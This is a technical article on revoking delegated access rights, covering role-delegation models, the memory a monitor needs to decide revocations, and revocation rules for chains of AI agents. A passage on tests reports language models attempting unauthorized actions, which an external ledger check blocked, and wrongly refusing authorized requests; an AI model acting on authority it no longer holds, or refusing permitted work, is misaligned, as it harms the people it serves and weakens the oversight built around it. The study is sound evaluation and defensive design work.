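Zhang and colleagues designed RDM2000 for organizations that need longer delegation chains. Their example is a police department where officers work together around the clock, and asking a security officer to approve each new arrangement would cause delays. The model includes role hierarchies, and a member can delegate a junior role instead of a whole senior one.

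RDM2000 records each delegation as a pair of memberships. For example, ((Amir, ward lead), (Beth, ward lead)) means that Amir, acting as ward lead, delegated that role to Beth. A sequence of such pairs that starts with an administrator's assignment is a delegation path. All paths that start with the same assignment form a delegation tree.

Each rule for delegating has three parts: a role, a condition that the recipient must meet, and a maximum depth. Suppose the hospital adopts the rule (ward lead, clinical staff, 3). Amir's own membership has depth 0 because an administrator assigned it. The following three delegations are then possible:

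1. Amir delegates ward lead to Beth, at depth 1.
2. Beth delegates ward lead to Carl, at depth 2.
3. Carl delegates only the prescriber role to Dana, at depth 3.

A member may delegate the role only if his or her own depth is less than the maximum the hospital sets, so Dana cannot delegate it further. If the maximum had been 2, Carl could not have delegated the role to her. Each member who delegates the role also decides whether the recipient may delegate it.

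Whoever revokes a delegated role chooses whether the revocation cascades. If it does not cascade, the revoker takes the target's place in the tree, because the people below the target would otherwise have no delegator. The table shows the results for this chain. Everyone keeps the roles that an administrator assigned to them.

| Revocation | Who loses a delegated role if it cascades | Result if it does not cascade |
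|---|---|---|
| Amir revokes from Beth | Beth, Carl and Dana | Only Beth loses it, and Amir becomes Carl's delegator |
| Beth revokes from Carl | Carl and Dana | Only Carl loses it, and Beth becomes Dana's delegator |
| Amir revokes from Carl | Carl and Dana | Only Carl loses it, and Amir becomes Dana's delegator |
| Carl revokes from Dana | Dana | Only Dana loses it |

The revocation in the right-hand column resembles Bertino and colleagues' non-cascading revocation, and likewise makes Amir answerable for Carl, whom Beth chose. When Amir removes Beth from the middle of the chain, Carl also moves up to depth 1 and Dana to depth 2. Under the model's definitions, if Carl had given Dana permission to delegate, she can now delegate the prescriber role to another person, which she could not do before Beth was removed.

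To simplify the model, Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can receive a role by delegation if they are already a member of it. Beth and Carl therefore cannot delegate the same role to each other, and no cycle can form. Two ward leads also cannot both delegate the role to Beth, so nobody can be in the position of user D in the eight-grant example. The system can therefore find everyone affected by a cascade by following the branches of a tree. But Beth cannot arrange a second delegation from Eve in case Amir withdraws his.

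Beth can still gain the privileges of ward lead a second way, through a senior role. Suppose Farah later delegates medical director to her. If Amir then weakly revokes ward lead, Beth keeps its privileges because a medical director inherits them. RDM2000 follows ARBAC97 here. A strong revocation would also have to remove Beth from medical director, and since Amir has no authority over that role, it might have no effect at all.

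A duration is optional in RDM2000, and a delegation without one lasts until someone revokes it. A member who sets a duration must also choose the kind of revocation that follows when it ends. In the police prototype, a project leader delegates a role to a reserve officer for 30 days, with a weak, non-cascading revocation at the end. Anyone to whom the officer had delegated the role would then keep it. That is useful if they are still working on the project, but the leader has to decide this when first delegating the role.

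The system can cascade the revocation immediately by searching the tree, or it can remove only Beth and check the path when Carl or Dana next tries to activate a delegated role. Zhang and colleagues consider the immediate method difficult in a distributed system because it requires a lot of computation.

Like RBDM0, RDM2000 has no rule for what happens if an administrator removes Amir from the role at the top of the tree. Zhang and colleagues leave this question for future work. Until a hospital sets its own rule, it is safer for Amir or the administrator to deal with his delegations before he loses the role, because afterwards the delegation path no longer begins with a valid assignment.

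### Two meanings of grant-independent revocation

In RDM2000, revocation is grant-dependent by default, so anyone who can delegate a role can take it back. An organization can also allow grant-independent revocation for particular roles. Either type can be weak or strong, and cascading or non-cascading, which makes eight kinds of revocation.

Zhang and colleagues describe grant-independent revocation in two conflicting ways. They first define it as revocation by any original member of the delegating role, as in RBDM0, so Eve could remove Beth. But in their rules on who may revoke and in their worked examples, the revoker has to come earlier in the same delegation path. Amir could then remove Carl or Dana without going through Beth, but Eve could not remove anyone.

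Under the narrower version, only Amir is above Beth, so grant-independent revocation gives no one else the power to revoke at the first step. It lets an original member bypass an unreliable delegate further down, but it doesn't help a colleague who needs to act while the original member is away. The formal rule meant to enforce grant-independent revocation matches neither description. It requires somebody to be on the path, but that person need not be the one revoking. Taken literally, it would let any user with an active role revoke a delegation of any role for which the organization had allowed grant-independent revocation.

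| | ARBAC97 | RBDM0 | RBDM1 | RDM2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may revoke | Any administrator whose range includes the role | Any original member of the role | Only the delegator | The delegator; others if the organization allows it |
| Cascade after a revocation | None between users | None, because delegates cannot delegate | Delegates lose the role when their delegator does | The revoker chooses |
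| If the person who gave the role loses authority | The assignment stays | No rule; the delegation runs until it expires or a member revokes it | The delegation ends | No rule if an administrator removes the original member |
| Dominance: what the target keeps by other routes | Senior roles after a weak revocation, but not after a strong one | No separate record of a second delegator | The same role from another delegator | Senior roles after a weak revocation, but not after a strong one |
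| Expiry | None | Always | Always | Optional |
| Maximum depth | No delegation | 1 | 1 | Set by the organization for each rule |

### Delegating work in a workflow

The need for a delegation often depends on a piece of work rather than a length of time. A workflow system is software that passes the steps of a process to the people who carry them out. In the hospital, it might send a patient's discharge from the doctor who checks the test results to the ward lead who gives the final approval. If Amir is away, every discharge waits for him unless he can pass his step to Beth.

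*DW-RBAC* (2007), by Wainer, Kumar and Barthelmess, adds delegation between users to role-based access control in workflow systems, partly because critics had found these systems inflexible without it. A user who delegates to another can revoke the delegation when it is no longer needed. The model formally defines how users assert, accept, execute and revoke delegations, and includes proofs of its main properties.

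Separating these stages is useful for revocation. If Beth has not yet accepted a delegation, Amir can withdraw it without interrupting any work. Once she has started to arrange a patient's discharge, revoking the delegation may leave the work half done, and someone else has to take over. A workflow also gives Amir a natural time to revoke, since the reason for delegating one patient's discharge ends when the patient goes home. In RBDM0, he would have to set the length of the delegation in hours in advance, and during that time Beth would have every privilege of a ward lead for every patient.

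### Who should be able to revoke

The argument for grant-dependent revocation is that it prevents interference. Amir chose Beth, knows what he asked her to do and remains responsible for the result. If Eve could revoke Beth's role, a disagreement between the two ward leads could stop work that Amir had arranged properly. Barka and Sandhu also expected grant-dependent revocation to make the process easier to control, but the system must then record who delegated each role, which becomes cumbersome with many users.

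The weakness of grant-dependent revocation is that members often delegate because they will be away, so the only person who can revoke Beth's role is hard to reach while she holds it. If she misuses it on the first night of Amir's two-week holiday, a system with only grant-dependent revocation may have to wait for him or for the delegation to expire. The problem is worse if Amir is hostile and delegated the role to an accomplice. In RBDM1, a security officer could remove Amir and rely on the cascade, but this would also end every honest delegation he has made.

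Grant-independent revocation deals with both problems if it lets any original member revoke. Eve can act immediately, whether Amir is absent or hostile. It also creates a risk of mistaken or malicious revocation, which depends on how much the revocation removes. With one-step delegation, Amir can restore Beth with a single command, although Eve could then remove her again. After a cascade in RDM2000, Beth, Carl and others may each have to repeat their delegations.

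Grant-independent revocation therefore seems the better choice for one-step delegation of roles such as ward lead, where misuse could harm a patient. A mistaken revocation does little harm compared with leaving a dangerous delegate in place for days. For long chains and routine work, there is more reason to let only the delegator revoke, with an administrator able to intervene in an emergency. The hospital should also notify the delegator when somebody else revokes the role. The police prototype logs every revocation and notifies the two users in the transaction. When a colleague revokes a role, those two are the colleague and the person who loses it, so the absent delegator may not find out.

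## What a system must record to revoke correctly

ARBAC97 needs only a list of each role's members, because an assignment stays in place when the administrator who made it leaves. A system with cascading revocation must record more, because a list of who has access now is not enough to determine who should keep it after the next revocation.

Suppose A owns a table in each of two systems. In the first, A has granted a privilege on the table to B, and B has granted it to C. The second has the same two grants and a third, directly from A to C. Every grant carries the grant option. In both systems, all three users have access, and chains of one or more grants lead from A to B and C, and from B to C. If A revokes the privilege from B, C loses it in the first system but keeps it in the second.

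Zhu and Wang also point out that current reachability may not be enough when the correct result depends on past grants. For each running agent, their protocol records minimal sets of root authority that would each justify the agent's access by themselves, and it records which set the agent is relying on.

### Residual authorization state

In *ResidualAuth*, Moonwon Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University define exactly what a system has to remember. They start with a history *h*, which is a sequence of grants, revocations and uses of a privilege. An operation is valid if the party performing it has authority at that moment, and a history is valid if all its operations are. The residual of *h* is the set of continuations *z* that keep the history valid:

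ρ(*h*) = { *z* : *h* followed by *z* is valid }

Two histories lead to the same residual authorization state if every possible continuation is valid after both or after neither. In the example, the continuation "A revokes the privilege from B, then C uses it" is valid only in the system with three grants, so the two systems are in different residual states.

A monitor is the component that checks each operation. To always be correct, it needs exactly as many internal states as there are residual states. With fewer, it would be in the same internal state after two histories with different residuals, so it would respond identically to a continuation that is valid after only one of them, and one response would be wrong. It doesn't need more, because the residual states can serve as its internal states. This is a standard theorem about automata, applied to authorization. A record that distinguishes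 *K* states needs log₂ *K* bits, so counting residual states gives the minimum memory.

### Many histories with the same reachability

Choi and colleagues use the path rule. Everyone who has the privilege may grant it and revoke the grants they made. Repeating a grant or revoking one that doesn't exist has no effect.

Their first theorem concerns a root and N other parties, with N at least 2. It states that at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different residual states can share the same reachability. The proof has five steps:

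1. Put the parties in order, starting with the root, and let each one grant the privilege to the next. These N grants form a chain.
2. Allow any party to grant the privilege to someone further along than its neighbour. There are N(N+1)/2 forward pairs, and the chain uses N of them, which leaves N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts.
3. Each shortcut can be present or absent, so there are 2^(N(N−1)/2) possible graphs. They all have the same reachability, because the chain already leads from each party to everyone after it.
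4. Take any two of these graphs and find a shortcut that only one of them has, say from party *i* to party *j*. Let every other party before *j* revoke its grant to *j*. They all still have authority through the chain, so these revocations are valid.
5. Let *j* try to use the privilege. No later party can have supplied it, because all the grants run forward. The attempt is therefore valid in the graph with the shortcut and invalid in the other.

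The case N = 2 is the example of A, B and C, where the only possible shortcut is A's direct grant to C. With ten parties besides the root, there are 45 possible shortcuts and more than 35 trillion graphs, all with the same complete table of who can reach whom. A system can distinguish them with only 45 bits, one for each possible shortcut.

### The cost in memory

The memory needed depends on the revocation rule. The counts below are for one privilege and omit the extra state needed for histories that already contain an invalid operation.

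| Rule | Residual states when N = 3 | Bits needed as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 8 | N |
| Path rule, with unsupported grants kept but inactive | 512 | N² |
| Path rule, with a cascade that deletes unsupported grants | 332 | Very nearly N² |
| The same cascade, with at most one grantor for each party | 29 | In proportion to N log N |

A system without revocation needs only one bit per party to record who has access, because nobody ever loses it. Once grants can be revoked, the system must record which of the N² possible grants exist, since each of the N parties could hold a grant from any of N grantors. Deleting unsupported grants saves very little space, because in most large graphs every party is reachable from the root and the cascade has nothing to delete.

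With 1,000 agents, N² bits is 125 kilobytes per privilege. A database can store that easily, so the quadratic growth matters mainly where memory is scarce, such as when an agent must keep the record in its own notes.

A limit on the number of direct grantors reduces the requirement. If each party can have at most Δ of them, the memory grows in proportion to:

N × Δ × log₂(eN/Δ)

Here e is about 2.718. Limiting the number of grantors per party reduces storage because the system only has to record which few of the N possible grantors each party has. For 1,000 parties, about 10,000 bits are enough if each has one grantor and about 19,000 if each has two, compared with about a million if there is no limit.

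When C holds the privilege from both A and B, C keeps access if either of them revokes. A limit of one removes this backup because the system rejects the second grant to C. RDM2000 similarly prevents existing members of a role from receiving it by delegation. A limit of two keeps one backup and still needs far less memory than no limit. But the earliest grantors can then shut out later ones, because any further grant fails until someone revokes an existing one.

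These figures are for a system in which one privilege covers both using a resource and granting access to it. They do not include denials, groups or expiry dates, so a system with those features would need its own count.

*ResidualAuth* also gives a minimum error rate for a system that keeps too little. Suppose *m* shortcuts are each equally likely to be present or absent, and the system keeps at most *b* bits of information about them. Someone then asks about one shortcut chosen at random. The chance of a wrong answer is at least:

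h⁻¹(1 − *b*/*m*), where h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The inverse takes values between 0 and ½, and the minimum error rate is zero once *b* reaches *m*. A system that keeps half the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time, and one that keeps 90% will be wrong at least 1.3% of the time. Reasoning about the incomplete record cannot reduce the error below these limits, but going back to the original record can. Real grants tend to follow patterns, so a good summary may do better than this worst case.

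Deciding one request takes less information than preparing to decide every future request. After a revocation, a path of grants from the root to a party proves that the party still has access. To prove that a party has no access, it is enough to identify a group that includes the root but not that party, and confirm that no grant leads out of the group. With *n* parties, this can require checking that up to *n*²/4 grants are absent. The next change to the grants may make either proof out of date.

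### What time-ordered revocation adds

Systems that follow System R's time-ordered rule also need at least N(N−1)/2 bits. The theorem's proof still works for them, because every shortcut comes after the part of the chain that supports it. But these systems must also record the order of the grants. In the eight-grant example from Bertino and colleagues, moving C's grant to D from time 60 to time 45 would leave the graph unchanged but let E and G keep access after B revokes the privilege from D.

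For each grant a user has made, the system needs to know which grants that user had already received, but it does not need the clock times. It also needs some of the repeated grants that Fagin's correction stores, and deciding which ones it can discard is harder than it seems.

The simple test, whether B has received the privilege again since its last grant to C, misses some redundant grants. Suppose users make these four grants, all with the grant option:

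1. A grants the privilege to B.
2. B grants it to C.
3. C grants it to B.
4. B grants it to C again.

B received the privilege again at time 3, so the simple test keeps the fourth grant. But C could make its grant at time 3 only because of B's grant at time 2. If the system deletes the grant from time 2, it also deletes the grants from times 3 and 4, so the fourth grant can never change an outcome. The system can discover this only by tracing B's new authority back through C.

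Whether a rule is redundant can also change during a clean-up. *On the Notion of Redundancy in Access Control Policies* describes three rules, the first of which has the same effect as the other two combined. All three count as redundant at the start, but removing the third makes the first necessary.

In practice, a system can use the simple test and keep some unnecessary grants. These take up space but do not affect who has access, whereas deleting a necessary grant can bring back the error that Fagin corrected.

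### Testing language models

An AI agent might have to judge from its own context whether a request is still authorized. Choi and colleagues tested this with invented events in a shared workspace. They built pairs of cases that had the same current permissions, reachability, final revocation and request, but opposite correct answers.

In one pair of cases, an administrator lets a manager operate a message channel and pass that privilege on, and the manager grants it to an agent. The agent then receives the privilege a second time, from the administrator in one case and from the manager in the other. After 27 routine messages that change nothing, the administrator revokes the grant to the manager, and the agent asks to post in the channel. The system should allow this only if the agent's second grant came from the administrator.

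A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both cases right. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore get no pairs right, and one that guessed at random would get about a quarter. The table shows how many of 16 pairs each of four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) got right. The extract was a selection of events, at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

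| Information supplied | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Extract and a placebo decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extract and the correct decision | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |

The correct decision came from a ledger, a trusted record of every grant. The placebo came through a tool of the same form but depended only on the request, so the benefit did not come from merely having a tool to consult. The models followed a correct answer when they were given one, which is much easier than working it out.

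Sixteen pairs are enough to establish a gap this large. A score of 16 out of 16 could come from a true success rate as low as about 81%, and a score of zero could come from a rate as high as about 19%. But all the pairs use the same basic pattern of grants, so testing more of them would not show how the models handle other patterns.

The patterns also had to be simple because the test ledger's rule and the path rule can disagree. In the ledger, each delegated grant depends on one particular earlier grant and ends with it, even if the grantor still has authority from elsewhere. The path rule would keep the grant in that case. Choi and colleagues therefore restricted the main set of cases to those in which the two rules agree, and proved that they agree there.

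Low scores with the extract alone don't show that a model reasons badly, because the extract may not distinguish the two cases. In a separate test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two extracts were identical in all 32 pairs, and the model answered none of the pairs correctly. With the full history it answered 30 correctly, and both errors were refusals of authorized requests.

Even a full history was not always enough. When the four open-weight models had to answer immediately from a complete transcript, none got more than 3 of 128 pairs right. In another test, they received the history in a compact notation and could analyse it before answering. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 got all 32 pairs right, Ministral 3 got 30 and Mistral Small 4 got 10. The two tests also used different cases and answer formats, so the time for analysis may not explain the whole improvement.

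Models can also fail to check a ledger available to them. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.6 checked the ledger in only 24 of 64 cases. It was right in all 24, but got 12 of 32 pairs right overall. In a later test with a different procedure, the system supplied the ledger's decision every time, and Qwen3.6 answered all 32 pairs correctly. A system that relies on such a check should therefore run it automatically.

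### Keeping the record up to date

*ResidualAuth* also tests whether models can maintain a record as events arrive. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read 64 events in batches of eight. After each batch, they used their previous notes and the new events to write updated notes of at most 1,024 tokens. They received the final revocation and the request only after the last update. For comparison, they also answered with the full history or with the exact ledger from just before the final revocation.

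The cases differed in how some of the earlier authority had ended. The table shows the number of correct pairs out of 32.

| How earlier authority ended | Information used to answer | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revocation | Own notes | 24 | 28 |
| Direct revocation | Full history | 29 | 27 |
| Direct revocation | Exact ledger | 32 | 28 |
| Cascade | Own notes | 19 | 18 |
| Cascade | Full history | 30 | 28 |
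| Cascade | Exact ledger | 30 | 31 |
| Expiry | Own notes | 14 | 15 |
| Expiry | Full history | 31 | 31 |
| Expiry | Exact ledger | 32 | 29 |

The exact ledger never needed more than 833 tokens, so lack of space does not explain the weaker results with notes. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because they described the ledger as complete but warned the models that their own notes might be incomplete.

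Choi and colleagues ran each set of notes through a program that tried four possible future revocations, to check whether errors came from the notes or from how the model used them. In the expiry cases, Gemma 4's notes passed in 30 of the 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. Qwen3.6's notes passed in only 13 of the 32 pairs, but the model answered all 13 correctly.

Gemma 4's notes on cascades were invalid in all 32 pairs. In some, the model had kept a grant but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. When the program skipped the faulty entries, the remaining ones gave the right answers in 31 pairs. A strict program would have rejected these notes, although they contained nearly all the information needed for the tested decisions.

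A separate program can stop a model's mistakes from taking effect by checking every action against the ledger first. Qwen3.6 went through 128 cases without this check and 128 with it, and attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect without the check, and none did with it. The program allows only what the ledger authorizes, so this result is almost true by definition and mainly confirms that the program worked.

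Qwen3.6 got no pairs right in either run. The check cannot make a model attempt an authorized action that it has wrongly refused. It also needs the same information about grants as any other monitor, so moving the record out of the model does not make the record smaller. If several agents share one service account, the system must link each request to the agent that made it, because the account's credential does not identify the agent.

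## Which AI agents should lose authority when a delegation is revoked

An exact ledger records which grants depend on which, but someone still has to choose a rule for who loses authority when a grant is revoked. SQL has one rule for all ordinary privileges, while the main protocols for AI agents have none. The best rule seems to depend on why a delegation ends.

### How an agent passes on authority

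Suppose a shop runs four agents. A schedules deliveries and B handles refunds. Both ask C to look up customer records, and C passes records in other languages to D for translation. All four need permission to read the records.

A person first has to authorize A and B. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user log in to an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identities, and register the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, a digital record that identifies the user and the agent and can limit what the agent may do. Other services check this token before they act on the agent's requests.

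An agent can then authorize a subagent in two main ways, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The agent can ask a central authorization server for a token with narrower permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one such token that names the user and the acting agent separately, so a service can see who is acting for whom. With some token formats, the agent can instead make a narrower copy of its own token without contacting the server. This avoids a delay, but the copy is harder to revoke because the server has no record of it.

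C has two delegators because A and B both use the same specialist, and neither needs its own copy. An agent can also serve several people with different permissions at once, for example in a team's chat channel. South found no popular protocol that supports this kind of shared agent.

### What current protocols specify

Three protocols carry much of this traffic. OAuth lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and uses OAuth for authorization. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that MCP and A2A standardize fairly coarse permissions and the way the two ends of a connection identify themselves.

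Liu and colleagues say that none of the three determines who else should lose authority when one delegator withdraws. OAuth revokes a token at the server that issued it, but disabling A's token does not determine whether D loses authority. South calls revocation along a chain of delegations largely unsolved, and notes that a user who revokes the first agent's access has no clear way to revoke the narrower tokens that other agents have created offline.

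Proposals for agent identity have concentrated on proving that a delegation is genuine. South and colleagues define a token that should carry an expiry time or the address of a revocation service, but their definition has no rule for delegations the agent makes in turn. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires services to check the whole delegation chain and each delegator to pass on no more authority than it holds. Its delegation security rules call revocation essential but do not specify how it affects anyone further down the chain. *AI Identity* lists the lack of a standard format for recording a chain among the obstacles to adoption by businesses.

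*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, gives the most definite rule. Every signed delegation in APS except a root names exactly one parent delegation, so the delegations form a tree. Only the issuer of a delegation can revoke it directly, and the revocation is permanent.

In the first draft, from March 2026, Pidlisnyi required every revocation to cascade to all descendants. The September draft gets the same result by requiring a service to check the delegation chain at the time of use and reject it if any delegation in it has been revoked. This works even if nobody has listed the delegations below the revoked one, so it also blocks subagents the revoker didn't know about.

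Each delegation has only one parent, but an agent can hold several delegations. If C holds one from A and another from B, C keeps B's delegation when A revokes the other. When C delegates to D, however, it must name one of the two as the parent. If it names A's, D loses that delegation when A revokes, even though C still holds B's. APS therefore works like Redell's capability trees, or like System R with a required label on every grant.

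In APS, a revoked delegation never becomes valid again. This "permanent" revocation is not resilient, however, because A or anyone else with the authority can issue C a new delegation a minute later.

### Removing only the agents with no path left

Liu and colleagues start from the opposite assumption in VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents. They treat an agent's delegators as alternatives, so the agent keeps its authority while at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. Let G be the graph of delegations, *e* the revoked one, and reach(G) the set of agents to which some path from a root leads. The agents that should lose authority are:

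T(*e*, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {*e*})

An agent belongs to this set exactly when all its paths used *e*. This is essentially SQL-92's path rule applied to agents. Two graph searches are enough to compute the set.

If A withdraws its delegation to C, C still has a path through B, and D has one through B and C, so no agent loses authority. A tree cascade, which removes the recipient and every agent below it, would remove both C and D. Liu and colleagues count this as an over-revocation of two agents.

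Now suppose that B never used C, and that D belongs to a translation company instead of the shop. When A withdraws its delegation, C and D should both lose their authority. If the shop's system follows only its own records, it removes C and misses D, which is an under-revocation of one.

If a mechanism removes the set M and the correct set to remove is S, over-revocation is the size of M ∖ S and under-revocation is the size of S ∖ M. Both numbers depend on the rule that defines S, and they measure how closely the mechanism follows that rule, not whether the rule is good. In the eight-grant example, System R's removal of E and G counts as an over-revocation of two if S comes from VERA, but not if it comes from Griffiths and Wade's definition.

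The translation company also needs to check the shop's answer without trusting the shop's servers. In VERA, each organization signs the delegations its agents make, and the recipient's organization signs a complete list of the delegations each of its agents has accepted. The shop proves that an agent still has authority by supplying one intact path of delegations. It proves that D has lost its authority by supplying D's list and showing that every entry is either revoked or comes from another agent that has lost its authority. A signed roster of all the agents prevents the shop from leaving one out.

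Liu and colleagues forged 40 proofs, each hiding a delegator that still supported the agent, and the checker rejected them all. With 2,000 agents, computing the set that should lose authority took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took about half a second. The method assumes that organizations are honest in the lists they sign and that the checker has already received the revocation.

### Two revocations at the same time

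Suppose A and B both withdraw their delegations to C. Taken alone, A's revocation removes nobody, because C still has B. B's revocation removes nobody either, because C still has A. A system that works out the two results separately and combines them will leave C and D with their authority, although neither has a path. The correct calculation removes the whole set R of revoked delegations before searching for paths:

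T(R, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ R)

The mistake arises only if both calculations start from the same graph, as they might on two servers that have not yet exchanged updates. A single server could avoid it by handling the revocations one after the other. Once the server had deleted A's delegation, B's delegation would be C's only remaining path, so the second calculation would remove both C and D.

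Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 200 random graphs, using 39,991 sets of two to four delegations to shared agents. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases on average, and never more than five agents. Real systems may differ considerably, because the graphs contained many shared agents and every set of revocations targeted them. But administrators often revoke several delegations together when they respond to a stolen key or close a project, and missing an agent in those situations can be serious.

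### The LangGraph study

Liu and colleagues also ran workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agent systems. They ran seven workflow designs and 18 variants of a customer-support workflow 20 times each, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 workflows, at least one agent had several delegators, and in 8, agents were shared across organizational boundaries.

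They then withdrew single delegations. In 320 of these withdrawals, a shared agent still had another delegator. VERA kept the agent's authority in all 320, while a tree cascade revoked it every time. Across 1,960 withdrawals, a tree cascade matched VERA's target in 35.7%. A cascade confined to one organization's records matched it in 49% and missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the target extended into another organization.

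VERA's score is perfect by definition, because the target is the set of agents with no other path. The useful finding is that agents in running workflows do have several delegators, so a tree cascade would interrupt work that nobody meant to stop. Repeated runs of a cell gave the same graph, so the 320 cases amount to only about 16 different ones, all from workflows that the researchers set up themselves.

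Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications that they did not write, and 31 of the graphs contained a component with more than one parent. This suggests that sharing is common, but the graphs show which components can call one another, not which have delegated authority. They leave the study of traces from large working systems to future research.

They used APS as their model of a tree cascade, citing an early version. Under the September draft, C would keep its delegation from B, so the score of 0 out of 320 does not apply to the current APS. The draft would still remove D's authority if C had named A's delegation as the parent.

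### Any surviving path or one named source

VERA's assumption that any one path is enough benefits the shop because refunds continue when deliveries stop and A does not need to know that B exists.

It also lets B unintentionally defeat A's revocation, as an independent grantor could in System R. If A revokes C's authority because C has been sending customer records to an outsider, and B doesn't know, C and D both keep their access. In System R the other grantor was usually a person a colleague could phone, but an agent that delegates thousands of times a day may have nobody monitoring it.

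A less visible problem is that C may use B's authority to finish A's job. Both delegations let C read customer records, and an access check based only on the permission does not distinguish reading them for a delivery from reading them for a refund. C can therefore go on preparing the delivery after A has cancelled it.

Naming a source for each action prevents this. Pidlisnyi requires every action to rely on a single chain and forbids services from combining the permissions or budgets of two chains. Under an optional rule, if the chosen chain fails, the system may switch to another delegation the agent holds only if someone has authorized the switch, and it must record the switch. C's work on deliveries then stops while its work on refunds continues.

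As with System R's labels, the drawback affects those further down the chain. After A withdraws its delegation, D can no longer translate records for refunds unless C had already given it a second delegation for that job.

VERA could achieve much the same separation if an organization put a task identifier in the constraints field that its permissions already include. Reading records for deliveries and reading them for refunds would then be different permissions with separate graphs, and the path rule would apply within each graph. A second delegator would still count as a backup if it had authorized the same task.

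Naming the task therefore seems the better default for agents, with backup delegators where someone has deliberately arranged them. This conclusion rests on argument, because Liu and colleagues measured how often the rules disagree but not how much harm each disagreement would cause.

### Authority that needs several approvers

Some actions should require more than one delegator's agreement. Suppose C may pay a large refund only if both A and B authorize it, and C uses D to send the payment. If A withdraws, both C and D should lose that authority. VERA's formula would let both keep it because a path through B remains, so it would under-revoke by two agents. Liu and colleagues exclude such policies and note that they need a different target.

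A general version requires at least *k* of *n* named approvers. With *k* = 1, any approver is enough, as in VERA, while with *k* = *n*, any approver can end the authority by withdrawing. Raising *k* means fewer withdrawals are needed to stop an agent, which also makes it harder to keep the agent working. If two of three must agree, the agent keeps its authority after one withdrawal but loses it after two, so a system again has to consider simultaneous revocations together.

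Pidlisnyi's draft discusses joint authority only as a possible extension. The rule would have to list the required members and state the threshold, and a service could not guess a missing threshold. Stopping an action could also need fewer people than starting it. This seems sensible for agents. For example, three managers might have to agree before an agent pays suppliers, but any one of them could halt the payments.

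The approvers must also be independent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent whose new version is approved by several certifiers that the new version itself controls. Zhu and Wang count approvals by who ultimately controls each certifier, not by the certifier's name. By the same reasoning, if A and B both take instructions from a single planning agent, their approvals count as one.

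### Four cases

The table lists the scheme recommended for each of four common reasons to revoke. A "strong" revocation overrides every delegator, including independent ones, as in Cramer and Casini's framework. The last column lists what tests or proofs support, and everything else in the table is based on argument.

| Case | Propagation | Dominance | Resilience | Who may revoke | Supported by evidence |
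|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Global, within the task | Weak | Non-resilient | The delegator, or whoever gave it the task | Agents often have other delegators whose work a tree cascade would stop |
| Agent replaced | Local | Strong | Resilient | The agent's operator | A system can switch agents in one step |
| Agent compromised | Global | Strong | Resilient | The operator; any delegator may suspend | Only the cost to other delegators |
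| Whole task tree stopped | Global, within the task | Strong within the task, weak outside it | Resilient for that task | The user who started it, or the user's organization | The system must compute the revocations together |

### When a task is finished

When a delivery is complete, A should withdraw the permission it gave C for that job, and D should lose any permission C passed on for it. C keeps B's delegation, because completing a delivery doesn't affect refunds. Nothing should block a new delegation, since A will probably need C again the next day.

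A may be a short-lived agent that shuts down before it revokes anything, so whoever gave A the job should also be able to end the delegation. In APS, this means revoking the grant to A. Pidlisnyi also describes an optional limit that ends a delegation once an authorized party records that the agent has fulfilled its purpose. Without this limit, a service that checks only whether a request fits the stated purpose would let C prepare a second delivery after the first.

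This scheme depends on correct task labels. If C labels D's permission with the refund job, by mistake or to keep D running, D keeps that permission after the delivery ends. System R had the same problem with its optional labels. The safest remedy is for the authorization server to copy the task identifier from the request C is handling, so that C never chooses it. Tokens that agents make offline would need a format that prevents the agents from changing the identifier.

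### When an agent is replaced

Suppose the shop replaces C with a newer version, C2. C should lose the authority it holds from both A and B, since it has no work left to do. A denial should also prevent anyone from accidentally delegating to C again. The shop's operators should make the decision to retire C, because neither A nor B can retire it alone. But A and B should each decide whether to trust C2, which may behave differently.

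D has done nothing wrong and should keep working, so the revocation should be local. Under the path rule, C2 can give D a new delegation before the old one ends, and everything D has delegated to other agents stays valid. APS requires more work, because a successor does not inherit its predecessor's delegations, and the delegations D has issued list D's old delegation as their parent. D and the agents below it therefore have to reissue all their delegations.

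Zhu and Wang show why the switch from C to C2 should happen in one step. If the system activates C2 and then crashes before it retires C, both can act. If C had a budget of 100 units and the shop replaces it with two new versions that each inherit the full grant, the two can spend 200 in total. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, one transaction retires the old version and activates the new one, which receives only the unspent part of the budget. If the shop restores an old version, the protocol treats it as a new agent, so it does not recover authority that had ended. The prototype passed tests with 16 crash points and 32 schedules of competing requests.

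Pidlisnyi leaves the order to each organization and accepts that a planned handover may include a short overlap. The overlap is probably harmless if the agents only read records, but not if they make payments.

A local revocation can be a mistake because it preserves the old agent's choices. If the shop replaced C because C kept picking unreliable subagents, D may be one of them. APS's requirement for new delegations would at least force someone to look at each one. An operator who doubts the old agent's judgement should therefore use a global revocation and accept the interruption.

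### When an agent is compromised

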